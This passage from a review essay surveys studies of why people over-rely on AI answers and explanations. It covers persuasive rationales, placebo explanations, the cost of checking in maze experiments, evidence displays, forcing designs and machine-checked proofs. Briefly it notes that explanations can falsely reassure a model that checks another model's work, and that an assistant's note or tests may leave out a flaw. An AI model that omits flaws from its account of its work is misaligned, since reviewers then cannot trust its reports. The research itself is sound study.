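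The researchers had not planted these contradictions, and all of them occurred on three questions that may have differed from the rest in other ways. The explanations were also short and needed no specialist knowledge. Kim and colleagues warn that readers may miss contradictions in longer or more technical text.

### Whether more persuasive writing persuades more

If explanations work by persuasion, a model that tries harder to persuade might get more agreement. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people. OpenAI's GPT-4o used a short table of facts to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Its predictions were right about 70 percent of the time, somewhat more often for income than for course results. Each participant made 20 decisions on one of the two tasks and learned after each one whether it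 was correct.

A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also read an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, and participants couldn't answer until it was complete, which made it harder to skip.

Marusich and colleagues found no support for their predictions that reliance would rise and accuracy would fall as the writing became more persuasive. Participants followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = .03). The increase with mildly persuasive explanations was not significant, and the effect tapered off with extremely persuasive ones. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups (p = .44).

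Plain, sober text raised acceptance more reliably than pushy text. The researchers found exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme explanations, which may have put readers off. This fits the idea that people respond to signs of competence, since overstatement is a poor sign of competence. Because plain text can also persuade, users can't protect themselves just by watching for pushy language.

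The unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence than it may seem. When an AI is right 70 percent of the time, accepting ten more of every hundred answers at random adds only four correct decisions. A modest rise in reliance could have improved accuracy by a percentage point or two, and a change that small could easily have gone undetected with about 1,600 decisions for each type of explanation.

A further analysis, which Marusich and colleagues hadn't planned and present as exploratory, suggests that explanations may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. People who saw only predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. If this effect is real, explanations did more than make people generally more likely to agree with the AI. The share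 of people who were more accurate than the AI was 30 percent with predictions alone, 31 percent with neutral explanations and about 23 percent with either persuasive style, but these differences were not significant.

An explanation can also convince readers without changing what they decide. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which David Martens and colleagues turned technical accounts of a model's predictions into short stories. Readers found the stories more convincing than the technical accounts in about nine cases out of ten and understood the model's reasoning better, but they did not agree with the model's decisions any more often.

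### Screening entries to a competition

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied a real selection process at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 entries to a global health equity challenge should go forward. They made some decisions without AI help. For others, they saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, either alone or with a written rationale.

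Such a competition has no established correct answers. The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. The panel had four members, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the consultancy Okoone. An "error" in this experiment is therefore a disagreement with the panel. Experts can reasonably differ over an early-stage idea, and an evaluator who follows a good rationale may sometimes be right when the panel is wrong.

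Evaluators with AI help were 19 percent more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales to the recommendations increased compliance further but did not improve the quality of decisions. Lane and colleagues link the compliance to how persuasive a rationale was and how consistent it was across the judging criteria. They also found some evidence that rationales led evaluators to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

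In an earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues separated objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, from subjective ones, which call for personal judgment. A rationale made no significant difference to how evaluators treated recommendations based on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. The pattern was the same for the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners.

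The same version reports a result that the persuasion view doesn't predict. The researchers tracked mouse activity and found that people who clicked more while considering a recommendation to reject an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when it came with a rationale. These people may have been sceptical from the start. Still, for some evaluators, a rationale seems to have been associated with more scrutiny.

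In a later write-up, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports that rationales substantially increased "false negatives", entries that evaluators rejected but the panel wanted to advance. These arose particularly when evaluators overrelied on the AI by following its wrong recommendation to reject. Okoone adds that fewer weak entries got through. The rationales seem to have made evaluators stricter overall, which would suit a fraud check better than a search for promising ideas.

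The accounts disagree on whether recommendations with rationales improved decisions. In the 2025 paper, evaluators did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not rationales were included. In the version that Wright quotes, only recommendations without rationales helped. In both accounts, rationales brought no gain over the recommendation alone. Okoone puts agreement with the AI at roughly 75 percent both with and without rationales, compared with 54 percent when evaluators worked unaided. If those figures are right, most of the deference came from the recommendation, and the rationales mainly changed which recommendations people followed.

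### Explanations with nothing behind them

If explanations persuade through their form, even an empty one should have some effect. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier evidence for this. Malin Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that "placebic" explanations, which convey no information, affected trust about as much as real ones. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, stating the classifier's accuracy increased trust even when the stated figure was only 50 percent, no better than chance.

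The placebo test by Lukassen and colleagues used the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 as stand-ins for human readers. The models estimated how far off a forecast of a French household's weekly electricity use would be. They saw the data with no explanation, with an explanation of that forecast, or with an explanation written for a different week.

| Text shown to the models | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
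|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose significantly with the real explanation (p = .002), while the increase with the placebo was just short of significant (p = .051). The two effects on confidence did not differ significantly. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever the text said.

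In another test, the researchers corrupted the forecasting data so that past consumption looked implausibly low in the cold months and implausibly high in the warm ones. The models recognised these forecasts as unreliable 30 percent of the time without an explanation and 15 percent of the time with one, even though the explanations accurately described how the forecasting program had used the corrupted numbers. These results are not direct evidence about human readers, but they matter for systems in which one model checks another's work, because the checking model may be falsely reassured in the same way.

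The results of an experiment by Spillner and colleagues often fit poorly with the persuasion view. They asked 80 participants to listen to short clips of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, read the lyrics and judge whether each song had come first or last. Participants then saw the verdicts of a supposed AI system, which contradicted them on about half the songs and was right half the time. Forty participants also saw bogus explanations. The researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT explain the verdict as if that line had mattered most.

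Seven of the 40 people shown bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 shown no explanations. Spillner and colleagues describe the group with explanations as slightly less likely to follow the AI, but a difference of three people could easily be chance, and the average rate of switching was 8 percent in both groups. The group with explanations had also been more accurate beforehand, at 70 percent compared with 63 percent, so they had better reason to keep their answers. The experiment gives no sign that bogus explanations persuaded people to follow the AI, though it doesn't establish that they discouraged people from doing so.

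Stated trust showed the opposite pattern. People who saw bogus explanations gave the AI a median trust score of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for those who saw none, although only 31 of the 80 participants completed that questionnaire. Nobody remarked that some explanations mentioned things the AI could not have known, such as the singer's delivery. According to Lukassen and colleagues' summary, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, again found that stated trust and actual reliance diverge.

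The Eurovision participants heard the songs and gave an answer before seeing the AI's verdict, which probably made them less likely to change their minds. Kim and colleagues' participants gave no first answer and mostly didn't know the facts. In the MIT Solve competition, rationales swayed evaluators on matters of judgment but made no significant difference on criteria they could check against the facts in an entry. Explanations may therefore persuade most when readers have no firm view and no easy way to check what they are told.

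## The view that the cost of checking decides

Another group of researchers thinks that people accept wrong answers mainly because checking them is too much work. On this view, users weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of catching a mistake, though rarely explicitly. An explanation helps if it makes checking easier. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people will often skip the check.

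In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out that people rarely use an automatically suggested reply to an important email to their boss. Accepting the suggestion takes no effort, but a bad one could be embarrassing, and reading it takes only seconds. On this view, as on the persuasion view, most explanations fail to reduce overreliance, but there is more hope for a remedy. If effort is the obstacle, an explanation that is easy enough to check should reduce overreliance without anyone forcing users to be attentive.

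### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this prediction with mazes, which researchers can make harder without requiring participants to have special knowledge. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people managed alone in a pilot. When there was an explanation, it showed the AI's route, which went through a wall if the answer was wrong. Participants first practised with the AI and got feedback on their answers, so they could learn that it made mistakes.

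| Study | New participants | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether the answer came with a highlighted route | The route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 170 | Highlighted route or written directions | Less overreliance with the highlighted route in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 31 | How clearly the route showed a mistake | No overreliance when the route changed colour at the wall |
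| 4 | 114 | A bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 per correct answer | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | The pay people had to give up for an explanation | People gave up more in harder mazes, and more for a highlighted route than for written directions |

In the smallest mazes (10 by 10 cells), people could find the exit almost as easily as they could follow the AI's route, so the route saved them little work. In the largest (50 by 50 cells), the route saved them a long search. Explanations also raised accuracy in the largest mazes, which suggests that people hadn't simply become suspicious of every answer.

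The written directions gave the AI's route as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right", which readers had to trace through the maze one by one. Compared with the answer alone, the directions did not reduce overreliance at any maze size, but they did not detectably increase it either. This is evidence against the idea that any explanation persuades people just by being there. But a list of moves lacks the fluency and confidence of a chatbot's argument, so it is a weak test of whether persuasive prose increases reliance.

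The third study found no overreliance among people who saw the two-coloured route, but the sample was too small to rule out a low rate. Only 15 people saw that route, and each saw three wrong answers. If people accepted 5 percent of such answers, a sample of 45 decisions would still contain no acceptances about one time in ten.

The fifth study measured how much people valued an explanation. Participants could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for one that also came with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find where the two options seemed equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as evidence that overreliance is a strategic choice. The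 study shows that people will give up credits to save effort, but it doesn't directly show that they make the same calculation when they accept a wrong answer.

Explanations had a much better chance of helping in the mazes than in most real tasks. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw that anyone could recognise, whereas a language model's explanation for a wrong answer often leaves the flaw out. Vasconcelos and colleagues call their explanations "perfect" and acknowledge that AI systems don't normally provide them. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a Stanford HAI article on the experiments, Helena Vasconcelos noted that developers have few explanations that are much easier to check than the task itself, and suggested that "maybe we need to build some."

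### Why a marked path helps

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally that an explanation can help a person and an AI together be more accurate than either alone only if it helps the person verify the AI's answer. A person with no quick way to check the answer can follow it, ignore it or redo the whole task. None of these lets the person keep the AI's right answers and spend effort only on its wrong ones.

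Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to what computer scientists call a certificate. Some problems take a very long time to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. For example, it can be hard to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once. Similarly, a marked path through a maze is easier to check than to find.

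Most explanations in earlier experiments did not make the AI's answer easier to check. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects but ends in disappointment. An AI wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, but the reader must still read the rest of the review to find out whether the classification is right. By contrast, if the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says he was born in Ulm, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence.

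Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people with AI help outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people also outperformed both when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

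Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already available. They judged that the explanations for law school admission questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did not. Cohen and colleagues later found that model-written explanations for the same kind of question made people more accurate than the AI. The newer explanations may have been easier to check, but without an independent measure of verifiability, the theory could fit either result after the fact.

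Even a good certificate may work in only one direction. A path through a wall proves that this route fails, but not that there is no other route to the same exit. Similarly, one unprotected input is enough to show that the programmer's database query is unsafe, but the programmer has to account for every input to confirm that it is safe. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze in which the user must say which of three exits is closest. They expect a path to the AI's chosen exit to be little help, because the user would still have to find the paths to the other two. Showing the shortest path to each exit would let the user compare them.

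For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. A printout of every weight in a large statistical model would be perfectly faithful, but no one could use it to check an answer.

### Tasks that are long and tasks that are unclear

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern to the maze results, which might suggest that explanations help most with difficult tasks. In their study, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and for about half the participants it also highlighted the words that counted most for and against its suggestion.

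Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they classified a biography without AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular profession, the difficulty score is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when their answers split evenly among the five professions. The researchers called a biography easy if its score was below 0.25 (more than 80 percent of people agreed) and hard if it was above 0.5 (fewer than 60 percent agreed).

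People accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions as the biographies got harder. On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies the highlights may have increased overreliance. The interaction between highlights and difficulty was barely significant (p = .039). When Zhang and colleagues compared each group's answers with its own answers without AI, the differences between the groups were not significant at any level of difficulty.

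The two experiments are compatible because they use different kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but its answer is clear once someone shows the path. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits several professions, and highlighting a few words doesn't show which is right. Zhang and colleagues call this second kind decision difficulty and compare it to reading medical images, where one scan may be much harder to diagnose than another despite being no more complex.

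The benefit on easy biographies is harder to explain by effort alone, since people could classify these quickly without help. Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect there. They suggest that people who already know the answer can use it to judge the AI's reasons. If so, explanations work best for large numbers of simple decisions, such as clear cases in content moderation, and worst for the decisions people most want help with. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a survey at an academic institute over about six months, AI use reached 74 percent for difficult tasks and 57 percent for simple ones. People's confidence that they could prove their answers correct declined on the difficult tasks.

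### A simplified rule for when to check

The trade-off between effort and gain can be written as a simple rule. A person checks an answer when

e × q × C > k

Here e is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, and q is the chance that checking would reveal an error if there is one. C is the loss the user avoids by catching the error, and k is the effort of checking. This is a simplification, and nobody thinks people do the multiplication in their heads.

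Suppose the programmer with the database query measures both losses and effort in minutes. The programmer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the query has a flaw, and that a check would find half of such flaws. A missed flaw would take 200 minutes to deal with later, and the check takes 8 minutes. The expected saving is 0.10 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 minutes, which is more than the check takes, so the programmer checks. If a confident explanation then lowers the programmer's estimate of the chance of a flaw to 6 percent, the expected saving falls to 6 minutes and the programmer stops checking.

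If the real chance of a flaw is still 10 percent, the programmer loses an average of only 2 minutes per query through this decision. But in 100 queries, all 10 flaws get through instead of 5. A small mistake about the error rate can therefore double the number of missed flaws, even though the programmer hardly notices the difference.

Under this rule, the same explanation can both persuade and help. If the assistant's note had pointed to the line that builds the sort clause, checking might have taken only 3 minutes, which would make it worthwhile even for a programmer who put the chance of a flaw at 6 percent. Written directions through a maze leave k high, and highlighted words in an unclear biography leave q low.

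Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, develop a more detailed mathematical model of the same kind. A worker who finds an error must also redo the task, so catching the error is worth less if the worker is likely to get the task wrong too. A small difference in how well people check can determine whether they check the AI's work or accept it unchecked. The model also separates the worker's interests from the employer's. In one illustration, succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, so the worker may reasonably skip a check that the employer would want. The results describe an ideal worker, and real employees may behave differently.

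The simplified rule treats e and q as independent, but they probably aren't. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who search for targets miss a larger share of them when targets are rare. In one of its experiments, individual miss rates were above 50 percent when a tenth of the items were targets. As an AI improves, its users may therefore become less likely to spot the errors that remain, even when they check.

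If checking isn't always worthwhile, accepting a wrong answer isn't always poor judgment. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. If unsure, that person would be sensible to follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person when the decision was made. F still measures how many errors get through, but it doesn't show whether the user should have tried harder to catch them.

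### Paying people to be right

If people weigh effort against gain, paying them for accuracy should make them more careful. The larger bonus did so in the mazes. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested payment in a setting where the AI was nearly always wrong. Their five experiments, with 3,132 people, tested AI advice, not explanations, so they are evidence about whether people weigh effort against gain in general, but not about what explanations add.

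Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. In the first two experiments, which offered no reward for accuracy, people without AI declined 36 and 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 and 3 percent for those who could ask an AI. The other three experiments also offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know".

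| Study | AI advice | "I don't know", unpaid | "I don't know", paid | Correct, unpaid | Correct, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| 2 | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| 3 | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 4 | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | Automatic | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Payment made people with access to AI more accurate in all three experiments. When advice was optional, paid participants also asked for it less often than unpaid ones, on 4.93 of six questions compared with 5.44 in Study 2, and on 4.53 compared with 5.27 in Study 3. But AI advice reduced "I don't know" answers by nearly the same amount with payment (19 to 33 percentage points) as without it (16 to 33 points).

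Participants with AI would have done better to decline far more often. Under these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50 percent. In Study 2, paid participants with AI were right on 17 percent of the questions, declined 2 percent and were wrong on the rest, for an average loss of about 6.4 cents per question. Those without AI lost about 1.3 cents. But participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, and anyone with that chance of being right should have answered. They may have weighed gains against losses correctly but held a false belief about the AI. Payment raises C, but it doesn't correct a false belief about e.

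Feedback might correct such a belief. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 450 people reasoning problems and a chatbot secretly instructed to answer some correctly and others incorrectly. Some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each problem whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed 92.2 percent of its right answers and 57.7 percent of its wrong ones, compared with 87.6 and 80.0 percent for people without payment or feedback. They were much better at telling right advice from wrong, with a d-prime of about 1.2 compared with 0.3. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, because participants received both or neither.

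### Habit or calculation

A critic could reply that much reliance on AI is habit, and that people acting out of habit never consider whether to check an answer. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults who depend on AI chatbots, describes habitual use across many situations, "regardless of appropriateness". But participants also gave reasons that fit the cost-benefit account, such as saving the time their own research would have taken. Such interviews can't establish which explanation is right, because people may invent sensible reasons for a habit afterwards.

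Payment and feedback reduced reliance in the mazes and in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave, so reliance is probably not just habit. But the remaining reliance was large. Even with payment and feedback after every problem, Shaw and Nave's participants followed more than half of the wrong advice they received.

People also respond less to an AI's errors than they would if they calculated carefully. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on 10, 30 or 50 percent of a set of diagrams. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it succeeded. If they had expected the same failure rates to continue and cared only about average winnings, they would have valued that chance at $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Their average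 bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, a fall of 6 cents instead of 20. Part of the difference may be reasonable, since success also depended on the participants' own instructions to the tool.

Habit may also change how much effort checking seems to take. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that after 10 to 15 minutes of AI help, people gave up more often when they had to work without it. If regular use makes independent work feel harder, a person who once checked answers may stop, even though the answers and the stakes are the same.

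This makes the cost-benefit account more realistic but harder to test, because almost any behaviour fits it if researchers can assume afterwards that checking felt difficult or that the user believed the AI was reliable. The maze experiments are the strongest evidence for the account because the researchers varied the difficulty of the task, the form of the explanation and the reward, and registered their predictions in advance for most of the studies.

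## The view that people need evidence and checks instead of justifications

In the maze experiments, the highlighted route ran through a wall whenever the AI's exit was wrong, so people could use it as evidence against the answer as well as for it. Some researchers think AI systems should generally provide this kind of evidence, which could show that an answer is wrong, instead of arguing for their answers.

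Probability theory gives a simple version of the argument. How much a piece of information should change someone's mind depends on how much more often it turns up with right answers than with wrong ones:

odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing it if the answer is right ÷ chance of seeing it if the answer is wrong)

Suppose 80 percent of the queries a coding assistant writes are sound. If the assistant attaches a confident justification to every query, sound or flawed, the presence of a justification leaves the chance that a query is sound at 80 percent. Now suppose the programmer runs a test that 95 percent of sound queries and 30 percent of flawed ones pass. If a query passes, the chance that it is sound rises to about 93 percent. If it fails, the chance drops to about 22 percent. A reader can also learn from finding a flaw in a justification, but justifications for wrong answers often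 leave the flaw out.

Supporters of this view have proposed several designs. A system can show the documents it retrieved, so that the user can check its answer against them, or explain why it is uncertain. It can withhold its answer until the user has made a decision, so that the user can compare the two. For code, it can supply tests or proofs that another program checks. *Show me the evidence* describes Tim Miller's "evaluative AI", which offers evidence for and against each option, much like a two-sided explanation, but recommends none.

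### Documents beside the answer

In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people assessed eight claims from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and Full Fact. Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available language model, had labelled each claim true or false and given its certainty as a percentage. The researchers chose the claims so that the label was right for half of them and the certainty was above 50 percent for half, with all four combinations included. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage restated as a sentence. Everyone could open two evidence documents by clicking boxes in the same window.

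Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The researchers settled on this choice after a trial in which they asked participants whether each claim was true. Those participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, since they could answer the question without it.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
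|---|---|---|---|
| Used right predictions (H) | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong predictions (F) | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| H − F | 39.3 points | 36.6 points | 37.3 points |
| Opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect reliance (p = .164), and d-prime, which measures how well people told right predictions from wrong ones, was about 1.0 in all three groups. People who had explanations opened fewer documents but were no worse at this, perhaps because the explanations quoted the relevant passages. Only three people never opened a document, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked a link.

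The experiment can't show how much displaying evidence reduced overreliance, because every participant had the documents. Sun (2026), one of the researchers, acknowledges in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that the design also doesn't isolate what each type of explanation contributes, and that the documents may have made up for weaknesses in the explanations. The safest conclusion is that explanations did no detectable harm when participants could reach the evidence with one click, though participants still used more than a third of the wrong predictions.

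Evidence can also persuade people for bad reasons. The researchers withheld the sources' names, and participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format, language and especially its use of statistics. A system that selects documents to fit its verdict could exploit this, and the researchers warn about evidence taken out of context. Trust in the AI also correlated negatively with reported use of the evidence (r = −.29) and positively with reliance on the AI's explanations (r = .26). These correlations are small, but they suggest that documents may give the least help to users who trust the AI most, and who therefore most need to check it.

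### Reasons for doubt

A certainty percentage shows the user that an answer may be wrong but not where to look for the error. It also affects people whether or not it is informative. In the fact-checking experiment, certainty was unrelated to correctness, yet participants used 62.6 percent of the high-certainty predictions and 46.5 percent of the low-certainty ones. Participants had no way of knowing that the two were unrelated, and in ordinary use a model's certainty may well be a helpful guide.

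Uncertainty explanations are meant to show users where a model's uncertainty comes from. In the method Sun describes, a program first finds passages in the claim and the documents that agree or conflict with each other and influence the model's certainty. The model then explains how these passages raise or lower that certainty. If two documents disagree, the user learns which sentences to compare.

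One claim in the experiment was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model judged this false with 31 percent certainty. Its explanation cited a headline, "No, a professor didn't say a windmill will 'never generate'" that energy, as evidence against the claim. It then cited the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested", from the same headline, as evidence for it. The explanation may accurately describe what influenced the model in each direction, but it gives the reader no reason to doubt the verdict. One participant called some of the model's explanations "very contradictory and confused".

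Sun found a similar conflict between faithfulness and usefulness when comparing two versions of the method. The researchers measured faithfulness by inserting words into the input and checking whether the explanations included the ones that changed the model's certainty. The version that stayed closer to the extracted passages did better on this test, but human raters found the looser version more helpful.

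### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Documents and doubts help only people who think about them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed a method from medicine, where checklists and pauses interrupt a doctor's first impression. They call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Their experiment predates chatbots and used a simulated AI, but it remains a standard reference for designs that make people think before they accept advice.

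The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. One of them also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs gave the same explanation, but participants had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

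| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (F) | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance significantly (p = .003), but overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67 percent with the forcing designs. Right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so a small loss of accuracy on the right ones nearly cancelled a large gain on the wrong ones. By this rough calculation, H − F still rose from 8 to 19 points, so people became better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

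The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the results don't show that deciding first is better than waiting or asking for advice. On the full task, which included the replacement, the drop in overreliance from 30 to 26 percent was also not significant. When the AI was wrong, people without AI still did far better than people who used a forcing design.

People did best against wrong AI suggestions in the conditions they liked and trusted least and found most difficult. They rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the ordinary ones, although average trust and preference differed little. The dislike was concentrated among people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. These participants trusted the forcing designs significantly less but gained the most from them. Their success on the full task when the AI was wrong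 rose from 2 to 11 percent, compared with a nonsignificant rise from 3 to 6 percent for everyone else. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would probably drop the forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using them only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

### Less overreliance without better judgment

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three further designs with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each of the 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars, first alone and then with advice. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time. The ordinary advice gave an answer and an explanation. One design added a reminder to verify the information, and another highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The third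 left out the answer, so participants had to work out which option the argument supported.

The rates below for the logic questions cover only cases where the advice contradicted a participant's first answer, so they are not comparable with the rates from the fact-checking experiment.

| Advice | Followed right advice (H) | Followed wrong advice (F) | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
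| With reminder | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three designs reduced overreliance, but highlighting and leaving the answer out also seem to have made people reject more correct advice. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing H by F, and only the reminder improved this ratio significantly (p = .04). The study made twelve such comparisons, so one result at this level could easily be chance. Everyone answered alone first, but those given ordinary advice still switched to the AI's wrong answer more than half the time, so deciding first evidently doesn't prevent overreliance by itself.

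None of the designs improved the ratio for the jars. Leaving out the last step of the calculation reduced the share of people who moved at all towards bad advice from 85 to 57 percent, but it also reduced the share who moved towards good advice, from 91 to 67 percent. Relative to the time they took on their first estimate, participants spent nearly twice as long on this advice as on ordinary advice. Many may have decided that the arithmetic wasn't worth the effort, as the cost-benefit account would predict.

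The highlighting may mark a word as uncertain because several synonyms would fit equally well. This lowers the probability the model assigns to the word, but has nothing to do with whether the statement is true. Participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty, but not how the researchers had calculated it.

If the reminder did help, that counts against the view that people need evidence, because the reminder gave them nothing new to check the answer against. It may have been enough on logic questions, where everything the reader needs is already in the question. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring such reminders after seeing them many times.

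People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they judged the advice well. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they made the right choice (p = .02). Asking users whether they feel sure enough to skip a check would therefore be a bad way to decide who needs one.

### Tests and proofs that a machine can check

With software, a computer can do some of the checking. The programmer with the database query could run a test that enters a malicious sort value and looks for other customers' records in the result. If they appear, the query is unsafe, however convincing the assistant's note is. But a test covers only the inputs that someone thought to try, and an assistant that omitted the sort column from its note may also omit it from its tests.

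Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find ones that make it crash. A formal proof can cover every input of a given kind. It starts from a mathematical description of how the program runs and shows, step by step, that the program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do or never do. A separate program, the proof checker, accepts the proof only if each step follows the rules of logic.

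A proof checker reduces how much the user has to trust the model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified. Fluency might help a false argument get past a tired reviewer, but it doesn't affect the checker's result.

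Language models can now write such proofs for software in everyday use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The researchers turned existing fuzz tests, which had each tried many inputs, into specifications that cover all inputs below 64 MB.

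According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, a program with 18,000 processor instructions needed a proof of about 600,000 lines. People are unlikely to read a proof that long, and they don't have to. The attempt to prove the code safe also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. A failed proof attempt can therefore also be useful evidence, because it may lead to the input that breaks the program.

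### Whether the proved property is the one wanted

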